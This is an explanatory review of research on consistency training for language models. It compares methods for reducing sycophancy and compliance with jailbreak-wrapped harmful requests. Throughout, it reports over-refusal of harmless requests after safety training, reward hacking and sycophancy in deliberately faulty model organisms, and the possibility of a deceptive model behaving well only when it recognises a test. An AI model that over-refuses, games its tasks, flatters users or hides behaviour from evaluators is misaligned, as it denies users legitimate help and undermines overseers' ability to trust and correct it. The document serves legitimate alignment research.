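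The harmless test sets are small, with 86 items from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so BCT's losses are about 10 additional refusals on the first and 26 on the second. The confidence intervals for XSTest overlap, so some of that difference could be chance, but the drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be explained that way. A prompted Gemini model judged all the responses, and on a sample of deliberately difficult cases the researchers agreed with its verdicts on refusals of harmless requests only 79% of the time. The tests also recorded only whether the model refused, not the quality of its response. The harmless items were chosen because they look dangerous, so an 18-point drop on them does not show how often the model would refuse ordinary users' requests.

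BCT reduced the Gemma models' willingness to answer harmless requests much less. The average share they answered fell by 2.5 to 5 points, while harmful compliance fell from 47–70% to 9–27%. For example, Gemma 3 27B's harmful compliance fell from 66% to 15%, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 95% to 91%. ACT barely changed the Gemma models' willingness to answer harmless requests, but it left harmful compliance at 48% and 58% on the two Gemma 3 models.

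The evidence against stale data was weaker here than for sycophancy. Gemini trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses complied with 12.6% of the harmful requests and answered 85.1% of the harmless ones. Many developers would prefer that balance to BCT's. However, models trained on the older responses scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been too recent for its responses to do the damage that GPT-3.5's did.

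### Whether over-refusal is the price of invariance

A model that was strictly invariant to added text would not make these extra refusals. It would answer a harmless question inside a strange story as it would answer the question alone. A model that refuses because of the story has become more sensitive to the added text, which now makes it refuse instead of comply. On this view, BCT partly trained Gemini to refuse prompts with this kind of text instead of ignoring the text, and some of that caution spread to plain questions with alarming words in them.

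The training data allowed this because the filter kept only requests that the model should refuse. Every target was therefore a refusal, and a model could lower its loss by refusing more. The data on users' suggestions contain no such shortcut, because the right answer varies by question. Irpan and colleagues note that developers normally mix in harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. The researchers left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would solve the problem.

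Two later papers support this expectation, though neither tests it on consistency training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to features of harmful training prompts that a model comes to associate with refusing. Adding generic instructions to the training data still left strong over-refusal, but adding harmless requests built around those features gave a much better balance. The harmless requests therefore need to resemble the harmful prompts.

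*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gets its counterexamples from the model itself by sampling four responses to each harmless but suspicious-looking prompt and training on one that is not a refusal. A model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of the time, and for 91% of the prompts at least one of the four responses was usable. If refusals were random, nearly all the prompts would have yielded a usable response. The other 9% are probably prompts that the model refuses almost every time, which are the ones where it most needs correcting. Because the model rarely produces a usable response to these prompts, a developer would have to get responses from elsewhere and accept some risk of staleness.

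The way the researchers chose the final models also contributed. For each method, they trained with several learning rates and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. A model that complies with 5.7% of harmful requests and answers 75.5% of harmless ones scores 0.84. One that complies with 15% and answers 81% would score 0.83 and be rejected, although some developers might prefer it. Irpan and colleagues report that some BCT runs lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety.

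Missing counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, since every method trained on refusals alone and the losses on Gemini ranged from about 5 to 20 points. But this variation, along with the small losses on Gemma, is evidence against invariance causing a fixed loss. Invariance would cause a real loss when the added text makes acceptable a request that the model would rightly refuse without it. The harmless test sets do not measure this loss, because their requests are harmless even without the added text.

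### Matching attention and MLP activations

ACT matches the residual stream, but a developer could instead match the outputs of either main part of each layer, attention or the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention determines how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the MLP then processes every token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a method for each part in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

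MLP consistency training compares the activations inside the MLP on the clean and cued prompts. For each shared token and each layer, the loss is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of activations. This quantity is 0 when the lists point in the same direction, whatever their size, and 1 when they are at right angles. The MLPs themselves stay frozen, so the model can lower the loss only by changing what attention passes to them.

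Attention consistency training aims to make the tokens of the question attend to the same words whether or not the user has added an opinion. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and the earlier ones. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these distributions on the clean and cued prompts, which measures how far each distribution is from their average.

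Gautam and colleagues trained five open models, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 4,000 questions that included users' suggestions. The table shows how much of the hint's original effect remained after training, averaged over the models. A value of 100% would mean that training had not changed the effect.

| Method | Held-out hint questions | MMLU with hints |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 78% | 95% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% |
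| MLP matching | 19% | 10% |
| Attention matching | 2% | 9% |

All three internal methods nearly removed the effect, while BCT barely reduced it. This conflicts with the Google results, in which BCT and ACT were about equal on two of the same models. Irpan and colleagues updated the attention parameters directly and searched for a good learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources. BCT may have needed more training. In a separate set of questions that includes politics and philosophy, an answer counts as sycophantic if it follows the user's stated identity. On these questions, all the methods left average sycophancy at 78% or more, down from 90%. A model with no such tendency would score 50%.

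Attention matching cut compliance with harmful requests from ClearHarm from about 50% to 23% and 24% on the two Gemma 3 models, and lowered it by 4 to 6 percentage points on two others. But on Qwen3-4B, compliance rose from 6% to 27%. That model had refused so reliably that only 65 of 400 candidate prompts passed the filter for training data, less than half as many as for any other model. BCT made little difference to any of the five models. Each test had 100 prompts, so the smaller changes may be noise.

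The new methods are easier to assess on faults with a different structure. In one experiment, the misleading text comes after the prompt instead of inside it. Because no token can draw on later ones, the prompt's activations are the same with or without that text, so the internal methods have nothing to correct. Before training, the added text raised harmful compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 on Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced both increases to zero. After ACT, they were 50 points on Llama and 80 on Gemma.

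In another experiment, Gemma 3 27B began to write in a distressed tone when a user rejected one answer after another in a long conversation. By the twentieth rejection, 62% of its responses to everyday requests showed marked distress. BCT, with the model's calm first answers as targets, reduced this to 0%, but the internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contains only the opening request, so most of the conversation has no counterpart in it. Gautam and colleagues recommend internal matching when added text surrounds an otherwise identical prompt, and output matching when the fault develops over a whole response or conversation.

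A third experiment shows how a method can suppress too much. If a prompt lists enough biographical facts about a person, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters starts to answer as that person, even if that person is a dictator. The researchers scored the model's answers to questions about power from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more benign views. With 32 facts in the prompt, the average score was 11 for 24 harmful figures, some of them fictional, and 90 for 20 admirable ones. Training on facts about a single dictator gave these results.

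| Method | Harmful figures | Admirable figures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 100 | 100 |
| MLP matching | 100 | 60 |
| Attention matching | 49 | 98 |
| ACT | 69 | 96 |

MLP matching made the model less willing to engage constructively even when the facts described Einstein or Rosa Parks. After BCT, the model never adopted anyone's identity, and training on facts about Gandhi had exactly the same effect as training on facts about a dictator. These results suggest that the model had learned to disregard biographical context altogether, although Gautam and colleagues say that BCT kept the distinction between harmful and harmless figures. Disregarding the context was harmless here because the model's ordinary answers were good.

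Training against one fault sometimes affected another. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT on harmful requests reduced the effect of users' hints by 58%, although the model's compliance on ClearHarm did not improve. Gautam and colleagues also report that training against distress made the model much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but the direction of this effect is uncertain because they give the same figures, 0.49 before and 0.87 after, as compliance rates in one table and refusal rates in another.

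### Training on the model's current responses

Han and colleagues still compared output tokens, but they replaced stored responses with ones generated during training. They call this method on-policy consistency training (OPCT), and its loss appears in the previous section. In the sycophancy tests, a user's wrong hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after OPCT, averaged over three models. Even without a hint, the models would have given most of the suggested answers that remained after training.

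Han and colleagues also trained three models on 100 harmful requests. On a fixed set of altered requests, BCT and OPCT performed about equally well, and both kept harmful compliance to 4% or less. They then ran a harder test, in which another model learned from each trained model's responses and adjusted its prompts. The results cover 83 requests that this other model had not practised on.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
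|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0% | 0% |

BCT's perfect result on GPT-OSS-20B is misleading because the trained model could hardly answer any questions, whether harmful or not. Its score on competition mathematics problems dropped from 90.6% to 6.8%, and its score on hard science questions from 62.6% to 3.5%. OPCT kept these scores at 88.4% and 57.6%, but it preserved less of Qwen3-8B's ability. That model fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on mathematics and from 57.1% to 37.9% on science, losses that are hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

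The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using stored rather than fresh responses, because other training settings differed. For harmful requests, BCT used a learning rate ten times that of OPCT and made five to nine passes over its 100 examples, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over a larger set. Some of BCT's damage may come from these settings. OPCT also takes longer, because the model has to write new responses at every step. Training on users' suggestions took about 48 hours in total with OPCT, compared with 2.5 with BCT.

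Han and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, which bears on what consistency training can be used for. They class sycophancy and compliance with altered harmful requests as failures of invariance, in which extra text changes a response that was right without it. In failures of compression, the model leaves out relevant information it has learned. For example, a model asked for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old may supply one without mentioning the choking risk, even though it would describe that risk if asked.

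For such cases they reversed the pair of prompts. The frozen original model receives the question together with the relevant safety fact and an instruction to mention it, while the model in training receives only the question. The loss formula is unchanged, but it now trains the model to behave as if the extra text were present. The model becomes more sensitive to the child's age, a detail of the request that it had been ignoring. Whether consistency training produces invariance or sensitivity therefore depends on which of the two prompts the developer uses to set the target.

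Han and colleagues trained models on facts about medicines, chemicals, cybersecurity and older people, and tested them on facts about children, animals and the outdoors. OPCT raised safety awareness more than ordinary fine-tuning did on two of three models and matched it on the third. The scoring was generous because a refusal counted as a success. In the published example, the trained model declines to give a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes and explains the risk, although the original model had been instructed not to refuse. On a separate test of harmless questions about similar subjects, outright refusals did not increase for two of the models. Llama 3.1 8B's score on that test fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal on a few of the facts.

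## Consistency training applied to models that already misbehave

In the experiments on Gemini and Gemma, the researchers filtered out clean prompts that the model handled badly, so it learned to copy mostly good responses. But a developer can't filter out a fault that nobody has noticed. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models faults, then applied consistency training to see whether the faults would weaken or grow.

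### Four deliberate faults

A model organism is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to show one particular fault. The name comes from the flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, made 108 model organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training.

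| Fault | What the organism does | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only returns the expected test results | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow one, here risky financial advice | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance | 40% |
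| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors | 78% |

The recipe for the sycophantic model organism comes from *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues. Whenever a user in the paper's training data proposes an answer, the answer is correct and the model confirms it. Agreeing with the user and doing the calculation therefore produce the same response. A small Gemma model trained this way began to confirm wrong answers too, including some about capital cities and medicine, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. Africa and Mani used only about 20 such examples, repeated ten times.

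They then applied seven methods, two of which were BCT and ACT. The other five use the organism's own answers to new prompts as training data:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the organism assigns the highest average token probability.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the organism's answer in at least one other format.
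- Self-refinement has the organism revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the organism grade its answer, then adds the grade to the text.

None of them requires a correct answer. Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their detailed results add up to 682, apparently because the first figure includes only half of the BCT and ACT runs.

The effects varied so much that their standard deviation was often larger than their average, so the main measure was sign consistency, the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent. A method with no systematic effect should score about 50%. A few extreme runs have little influence on this measure, but it counts a drop of half a point the same as a drop of 50 points.

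### Which faults shrank and which grew

ACT and BCT had the largest effects. Changes are in percentage points, and each row covers 20 runs per method.

| Fault | ACT: runs with a fall | ACT: average change | BCT: runs with a fall | BCT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
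| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

The rise in sycophancy was statistically significant for ACT but not for BCT. Neither method had a significant effect on spurious correlations. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlations in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. The conference listing uses an earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which fits these mixed results better than the final one.

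The large falls may partly reflect damage to the models. A model that can no longer write working code, for example, can't cheat convincingly on a coding test. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the model organisms averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. The exact loss is uncertain because the paper's results for those five methods are inconsistent. They average about 52% when broken down by method and about 33% when broken down by model, though both breakdowns should cover the same 482 runs.

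ACT and BCT do not usually cause this damage. Irpan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on clean questions in the larger Gemma models, and Gautam and colleagues report that general ability stayed almost unchanged after every kind of consistency training they tried. Africa and Mani's implementation may partly explain the difference. The main text of their paper describes BCT as imitating a saved response, but the appendix describes matching token probabilities wherever the clean and cued sequences overlap, which would differ from the original BCT method.

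Consistency training also reduced mild emergent misalignment more than severe misalignment. A judge model scored responses from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values. In a check on 75 runs, the share of responses scoring below 40 fell by 6.7 percentage points, but the share scoring below 20 fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Some of these methods generate several answers and keep the one with the best score. Africa and Mani proved a simple result about when this makes a fault more common. Let *s* be an answer's score and let

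η(*s*) = P(answer shows the fault | its score is *s*).

Suppose the answers to a prompt are sampled independently and ties in score are broken at random. If η never decreases as the score rises, keeping the highest-scoring of *k* answers never makes the fault less common than in a single random answer, and neither does increasing *k* further reduce it. If η never increases as the score rises, selection and larger *k* never make the fault more common.

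For example, suppose half of an organism's answers receive a high score and half a low one. Of the high-scoring answers, 60% agree with a user's mistake, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 40% of the time. With three samples, the chance that at least one has a high score is 7/8, so the selected answer is sycophantic with probability

7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.55.

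Fine-tuning on these selected answers would teach the model organism to agree more often. If the two percentages were swapped, the selected answer would be sycophantic only 25% of the time. If both were 40%, selection would make no difference.

Most of the real curves were nearly flat. Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score and usually found that the rate of the fault differed by less than 10 percentage points across groups. In one 70-billion-parameter model organism, for example, reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%. Selecting answers by score can't move the rate outside the range of its curve, so it can't produce a change of 20 or 30 points when the curve spans fewer than 10.

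The paper also varied the number of answers sampled per prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model organism. With one answer, and therefore no selection, reward hacking fell by 15% to 22%, depending on the method. Sampling more answers usually gave a smaller reduction, and diverse decoding with two or four answers increased reward hacking. These figures may not be percentage points, because the paper gives a starting rate of 23% in this test but lists a fall of 39% in a related test on the same kind of organism.

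### A shift in the training data

Africa and Mani think most of the effect comes from how the training answers, as a group, differ from the answers the organism would normally give. Training a model on plain random samples of its own answers should not change its behavior systematically, because the data would match what it already does. The methods instead favour probable answers, revise drafts or add grades. Africa and Mani define the resulting shift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the training answers and the organism's usual answers.

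The evidence for this account is indirect. It consists of the flat score curves, the success of training without selection, and a test that replaced some of an organism's answers with another model's. Replacing half of them with answers from a model of the same size made the reduction in reward hacking larger, while using answers from a stronger model almost eliminated the reduction. The source of the answers therefore seemed to matter more than their quality. However, the two versions of this test differed by about five points even before any answers were replaced, so some of the contrast is noise.

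The researchers distinguish brittle faults from coherent ones to explain why the same kind of training reduces one fault and increases another. Training on typical answers tends to dilute a brittle fault, which takes many forms, but reinforces a coherent fault, which takes much the same form every time. When model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) of two sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, whereas the reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing the test cases.

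*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary instruction-tuned models. Training by majority vote tended to strengthen the dominant behavior, and it strengthened uniform refusals more than varied harmful answers.

However, some of the tenfold difference between reward hacking and sycophancy may come from the tasks rather than the misbehaviors themselves. Even honest answers to the sycophancy problems, which are about greatest common divisors, probably look alike, while the reward-hacking prompts cover many different tasks.

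Reward hacking also no longer looked brittle in the largest models. With the five methods that use the organism's own answers, it increased in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they ran each combination of model and method only once.

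### What the self-training control shows

A control experiment helps separate the effect of selecting or revising answers from the effect of self-training in general. The organism generated one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and was then trained on those answers. The table compares the average change with the range across the five methods that use the organism's own answers.

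| Fault | Self-training control | Five consistency methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −27.7 to −1.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −5.3 to +0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | −1.7 to +7.8 |

The control reduced reward hacking more than three of the five methods did, which supports the idea that self-training alone can reduce it. But diverse decoding reduced it by nearly four times as much as the control, so self-training doesn't fully explain the improvement. Average changes in emergent misalignment were small throughout.

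Four of the five methods raised sycophancy by 4 to 8 points on average, and the control did not raise it. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection amplify sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with their flat score curves, including those for sycophancy. The two largest rises came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, neither of which involves choosing among several answers, so the result about selection does not apply to them. Revising a draft or adding a grade may change the answers in some other way.

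The statistical evidence for the difference is also thin. In paired comparisons with the control, only multi-view consistency amplified sycophancy significantly more (p = 0.042, uncorrected for testing several methods). Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, close to the 24% for self-refinement and self-rewarding. The control always chose the most probable token, while most of the other methods sampled at random, so the procedures differed in more than selection.

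Another experiment used a separate reward model to choose among the organism's answers, as many developers do when training ordinary models. Sycophancy increased in 18 of 20 runs, but by only 1.5 points on average.

### One base model accounts for most of the average rise

Africa and Mani also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version. They gave both the same faults and then applied the five methods that train on the organism's own answers. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both.

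They conclude that instruction tuning protects against the amplification of sycophancy. Sycophancy responded differently in two versions of one model, which is also evidence against treating coherence as a property of sycophancy in general. Perhaps the instruction-tuned version still corrected users often enough for its own answers to preserve that habit. The two versions may also have started with different rates of sycophancy, which would affect how far it could rise.

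These methods increased sycophancy by an average of about 4 points across five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but the evidence for a large rise comes mainly from one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base Llama model and fell by 0.2 in its instruction-tuned version. If the models contributed equally to the average, the other three rose by an average of only 0.3 points. Two of those three, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models. Small increases were still common elsewhere.

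### Why the reference behavior has to be good

The clearest condition for consistency training to help doesn't depend on whether a fault is brittle or coherent. Let *p* be how often a fault appears on cued prompts and *q* how often it appears on clean ones. If training makes the cued behavior match the clean behavior exactly, the rate on cued prompts changes by

*q* − *p*.

A model that misbehaves on 40% of altered prompts and 5% of clean ones, as in the rate-matching example, should improve by 35 points on the altered prompts, but one with rates of 60% and 80% should get worse by 20 points. Consistency increases in both cases, and the objective does not measure which behavior is better. Methods without a clean prompt have the same problem, because they use the model's own selected or revised answer as the reference.

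Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to how the models behaved before consistency training. An ordinary model's response to a clean prompt is usually not sycophantic, so training the model to copy that response reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already sycophantic, so the responses they learned to copy were often sycophantic too.

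This argument is sound in general, but it fits their ACT and BCT experiments less well than it first appears. In their published example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the cued prompt adds the user's belief that the answer is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so an organism that can still do the arithmetic should answer 7, and learning to copy that answer on the cued prompt should reduce sycophancy. The loss of general ability may instead explain some of the increase. The judge had to label each response "agreed" or "corrected", and a damaged model would presumably give fewer recognizable corrections.

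Gautam and Shah provide a more direct test in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*. They trained three instruction-tuned models on harmful advice, such as advice about extreme sports. Each example included an instruction stating that the model gives dangerous sports advice but is otherwise helpful and harmless. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the harmful behavior appear only when the instruction is present, and not in ordinary use.

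Without the instruction, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to general questions. When Gautam and Shah restored it in the sports experiment, 29% to 40% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model. They then collected about 200 good responses from each model without the instruction, and used BCT to train the model to give the same responses with the instruction. Misalignment fell to nearly zero. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions reduced misalignment only partly, so additional training alone doesn't explain the result.

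These model organisms also had deliberate faults, but they behaved well on clean prompts, and BCT extended that good behavior to the cued prompts. In the sports experiment, the effect carried over to reworded instructions and to indirect ones, such as asking the model to speak as an extreme-sports professional. At most 3% of the answers to these prompts were misaligned.

A reader of the post asked whether such training might teach a model to ignore instructions in general, or to ignore an explicit request for bad advice instead of openly refusing it. The experiments did not settle this. Learning to disregard a developer's instructions would be a serious problem for a model meant to follow them.

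A developer can check the condition before training by having someone judge a sample of clean responses to estimate *q*. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behavior both before and after it. One of their results shows why the later test is needed. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs, even though several of the organisms' original faults had become less common.

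### How far organisms represent deployed models

Researchers know in advance which fault a model organism has, but they can rarely know this about a deployed model. However, the training that installs the fault can change much else about the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published organisms built to follow hidden decision rules. Their conversational quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them with preference optimization reversed much of the loss, so part of the damage came from the training recipe rather than the hidden rules.

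The training recipe can also affect an experiment's results when the visible fault is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that inspect internal activations still detected the quirks much more easily in some versions than in others, and the ranking of training methods by ease of detection varied with the quirk and the tool. These experiments tested detection rather than consistency training, but they suggest that two organisms can behave alike while encoding a fault differently, so ACT, which acts on internal activations, might affect them differently.

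Africa and Mani installed all four faults by supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the effects depend on that method. The faults were also probably far stronger than those in a typical deployed model. Their sycophantic models confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided 86% of wrong suggestions even before consistency training. The tests differ, but this gap may help explain why average results on ordinary models can be good. A deployed model may still respond badly to clean prompts on a few subjects, and BCT would reinforce those responses even as the average improved.

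Africa and Mani did not test models that pursue a hidden goal or deceive their developers. They expect such behavior to be coherent and therefore more likely to survive consistency training. A more immediate problem is that a deceptive model might give good responses whenever it recognized a test. A developer would then measure a low *q*, but the model could still generate bad training targets on prompts it did not recognize as tests.

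## Hints that happen to be right: four methods compared

The original tests of BCT, ACT, attention consistency training and RMCT used only hints that pointed to wrong answers. A model that ignores every hint gets a perfect score on such tests, even though it would also ignore users who are right. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues trained models with all four methods on the same questions, then tested them with both right and wrong hints. Right hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and most of the training worked poorly when the hint came after the answer options.

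### The shared experiment

The comparison used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every cued training prompt began with a user's suggestion, such as "I believe the best solution is B". The suggestion was right for 239 questions, about 20%, and wrong for the rest. BCT trained the model to reproduce its own answers to the clean prompt, which lacked the suggestion. ACT and attention matching trained it to reproduce its internal states on that prompt. RMCT equalized how often the model gave the suggested letter.

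The main test used 400 new questions and six wordings of the hint. Each hint appeared in four places: before the question, between the question and the options, just after the options, and after the final instruction to answer with a letter. In each place it named either the correct option or a wrong one.

Harmful cue following measures how often a wrong hint makes a model choose the suggested option on questions it answers correctly without a hint. For example, a model that answers Canberra without a hint might switch to Sydney. Helpful cue following measures how often a right hint makes a model answer correctly on questions it gets wrong without one. Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if it lowers harmful following by at least 5 percentage points and helpful following by no more than half as much.

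The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, though often after seeing the results of earlier ones. Of 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the predictions, but several were too close to score confidently given the margin of error. Some of the most informative comparisons were exploratory and had no advance prediction. The models answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing first.

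### How well the methods resisted wrong hints

All four methods reduced harmful following of the kind of hint used in training. The table also gives the average for five other kinds, such as a wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn. These figures come from a separate test set in which the hint's position varied.

| Training | Gemma, trained hint | Gemma, other hints | Llama, trained hint | Llama, other hints |
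|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| Attention matching | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly an artefact of a preference for the letter D. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions without hints, and a model that favours D will switch to another letter less often. After adjusting for this preference, RMCT's improvement on the other hints was close to BCT's. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

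The methods' ranking is less certain than their effectiveness, because each method kept its own settings for the number of updates and the parts of the model it changed. When Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT in its inventors' setup, with written reasoning, training reduced switches to the suggested answer from 65% to about 36%. The inventors' logs show a fall to about 14%.

### Right hints lose as much influence as wrong ones

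Helpful and harmful following involve different questions, so comparing them directly can mislead. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, which would make it more likely to follow any hint on those questions. To remove this difference, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and gave it a hint naming either the correct option or a wrong option it had not chosen. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training, when the hint came before the options.

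| Method | Gemma, right hint | Gemma, wrong hint | Llama, right hint | Llama, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

The two drops differ by at most 7 percentage points. After RMCT, Gemma still followed right hints more often than wrong ones, but right hints helped it 50 percentage points less than before.

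The result was similar across all four positions. Helpful following fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful following, whereas a method would need a ratio of 0.5 or less to count as selective. The exception was BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because harmful following barely fell.

The training objectives make this result likely. BCT draws each target from *p*₀, the model's original distribution of answers to the clean prompt. Its loss is therefore lowest when

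*p*(answer | cued prompt) = *p*₀(answer | clean prompt).

The right-hand side does not depend on the hint. In the earlier example, a suggestion from a user who is right 70% of the time should raise the probability of option B from 0.3 to 0.75, but a model that fully minimizes the BCT loss leaves it at 0.3. The other objectives also reach their optimum when the hint has no effect, whether on activations, attention or how often the model gives the suggested answer, and none of them includes the correct answer.

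BCT's training data did little to preserve the influence of right hints. Of the 239 questions with a right hint, the target contradicted the hint on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama, because the model's own clean answer was different. The objective alone does not determine how much influence right hints lose, since training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. In the experiment, right hints lost much of their influence under all four methods.

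This training has a similar drawback in larger models. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's. Agreement with a user who suggested the correct answer fell from 92% to 76% in one model and from 89% to 50% in the other.

Tang and Khanna also tested a variant whose targets mention the user's pressure before answering. On questions the two models could answer without help, they agreed with a correct user 91% and 77% of the time, down from 95% and 96%. On questions they couldn't answer alone, agreement fell from 82% to 30% and from 81% to 25%, so most of the loss came where the user's help was most valuable. Tang and Khanna argue that a model can't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones on these questions, so declining both is defensible. But before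 training, the models accepted false suggestions on only 58% and 45% of the same questions, which suggests that they could distinguish the two to some extent.

### The position of the hint

The third user in the opening example writes "I think the answer is B" after listing the options. Most of the training in this experiment would have helped that user little, because every training hint came before the question. The table shows the share of harmful following that each method removed at each position. A negative number means training made the model follow wrong hints more often.

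| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, attention matching | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
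| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Llama trained with RMCT was the clear exception. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that every method's effect on Llama would be at least 30 percentage points weaker when the hint came after the options than when it came before the question, but RMCT's effect was only 23 points weaker when the hint came just after the options. Gemma's RMCT figures look similar but depend heavily on its tendency to answer D. A stricter count treats every wrong answer as following the hint and leaves out questions whose correct answer is the letter the model picks most often. By that count, RMCT removed only 18% of Gemma's harmful following when the hint came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end, compared with 63% and 51% for Llama.

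Position still mattered among hints that had been about equally persuasive before training. ACT on Llama removed 82% of harmful following when these hints came before the options and 17% when they came after. The hints were matched this way because those after the options were generally more persuasive to begin with, which might have explained the pattern. Wording mattered much less than position. For most methods, new phrasings lost about as much influence as familiar ones.

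ACT and attention matching may have failed partly because a hint at the end can't change how the model represents the question and options before it, so corrections learned there have nothing to act on. This doesn't explain why BCT also failed on Llama, or why RMCT did so much better.

### The heads that carry the hint

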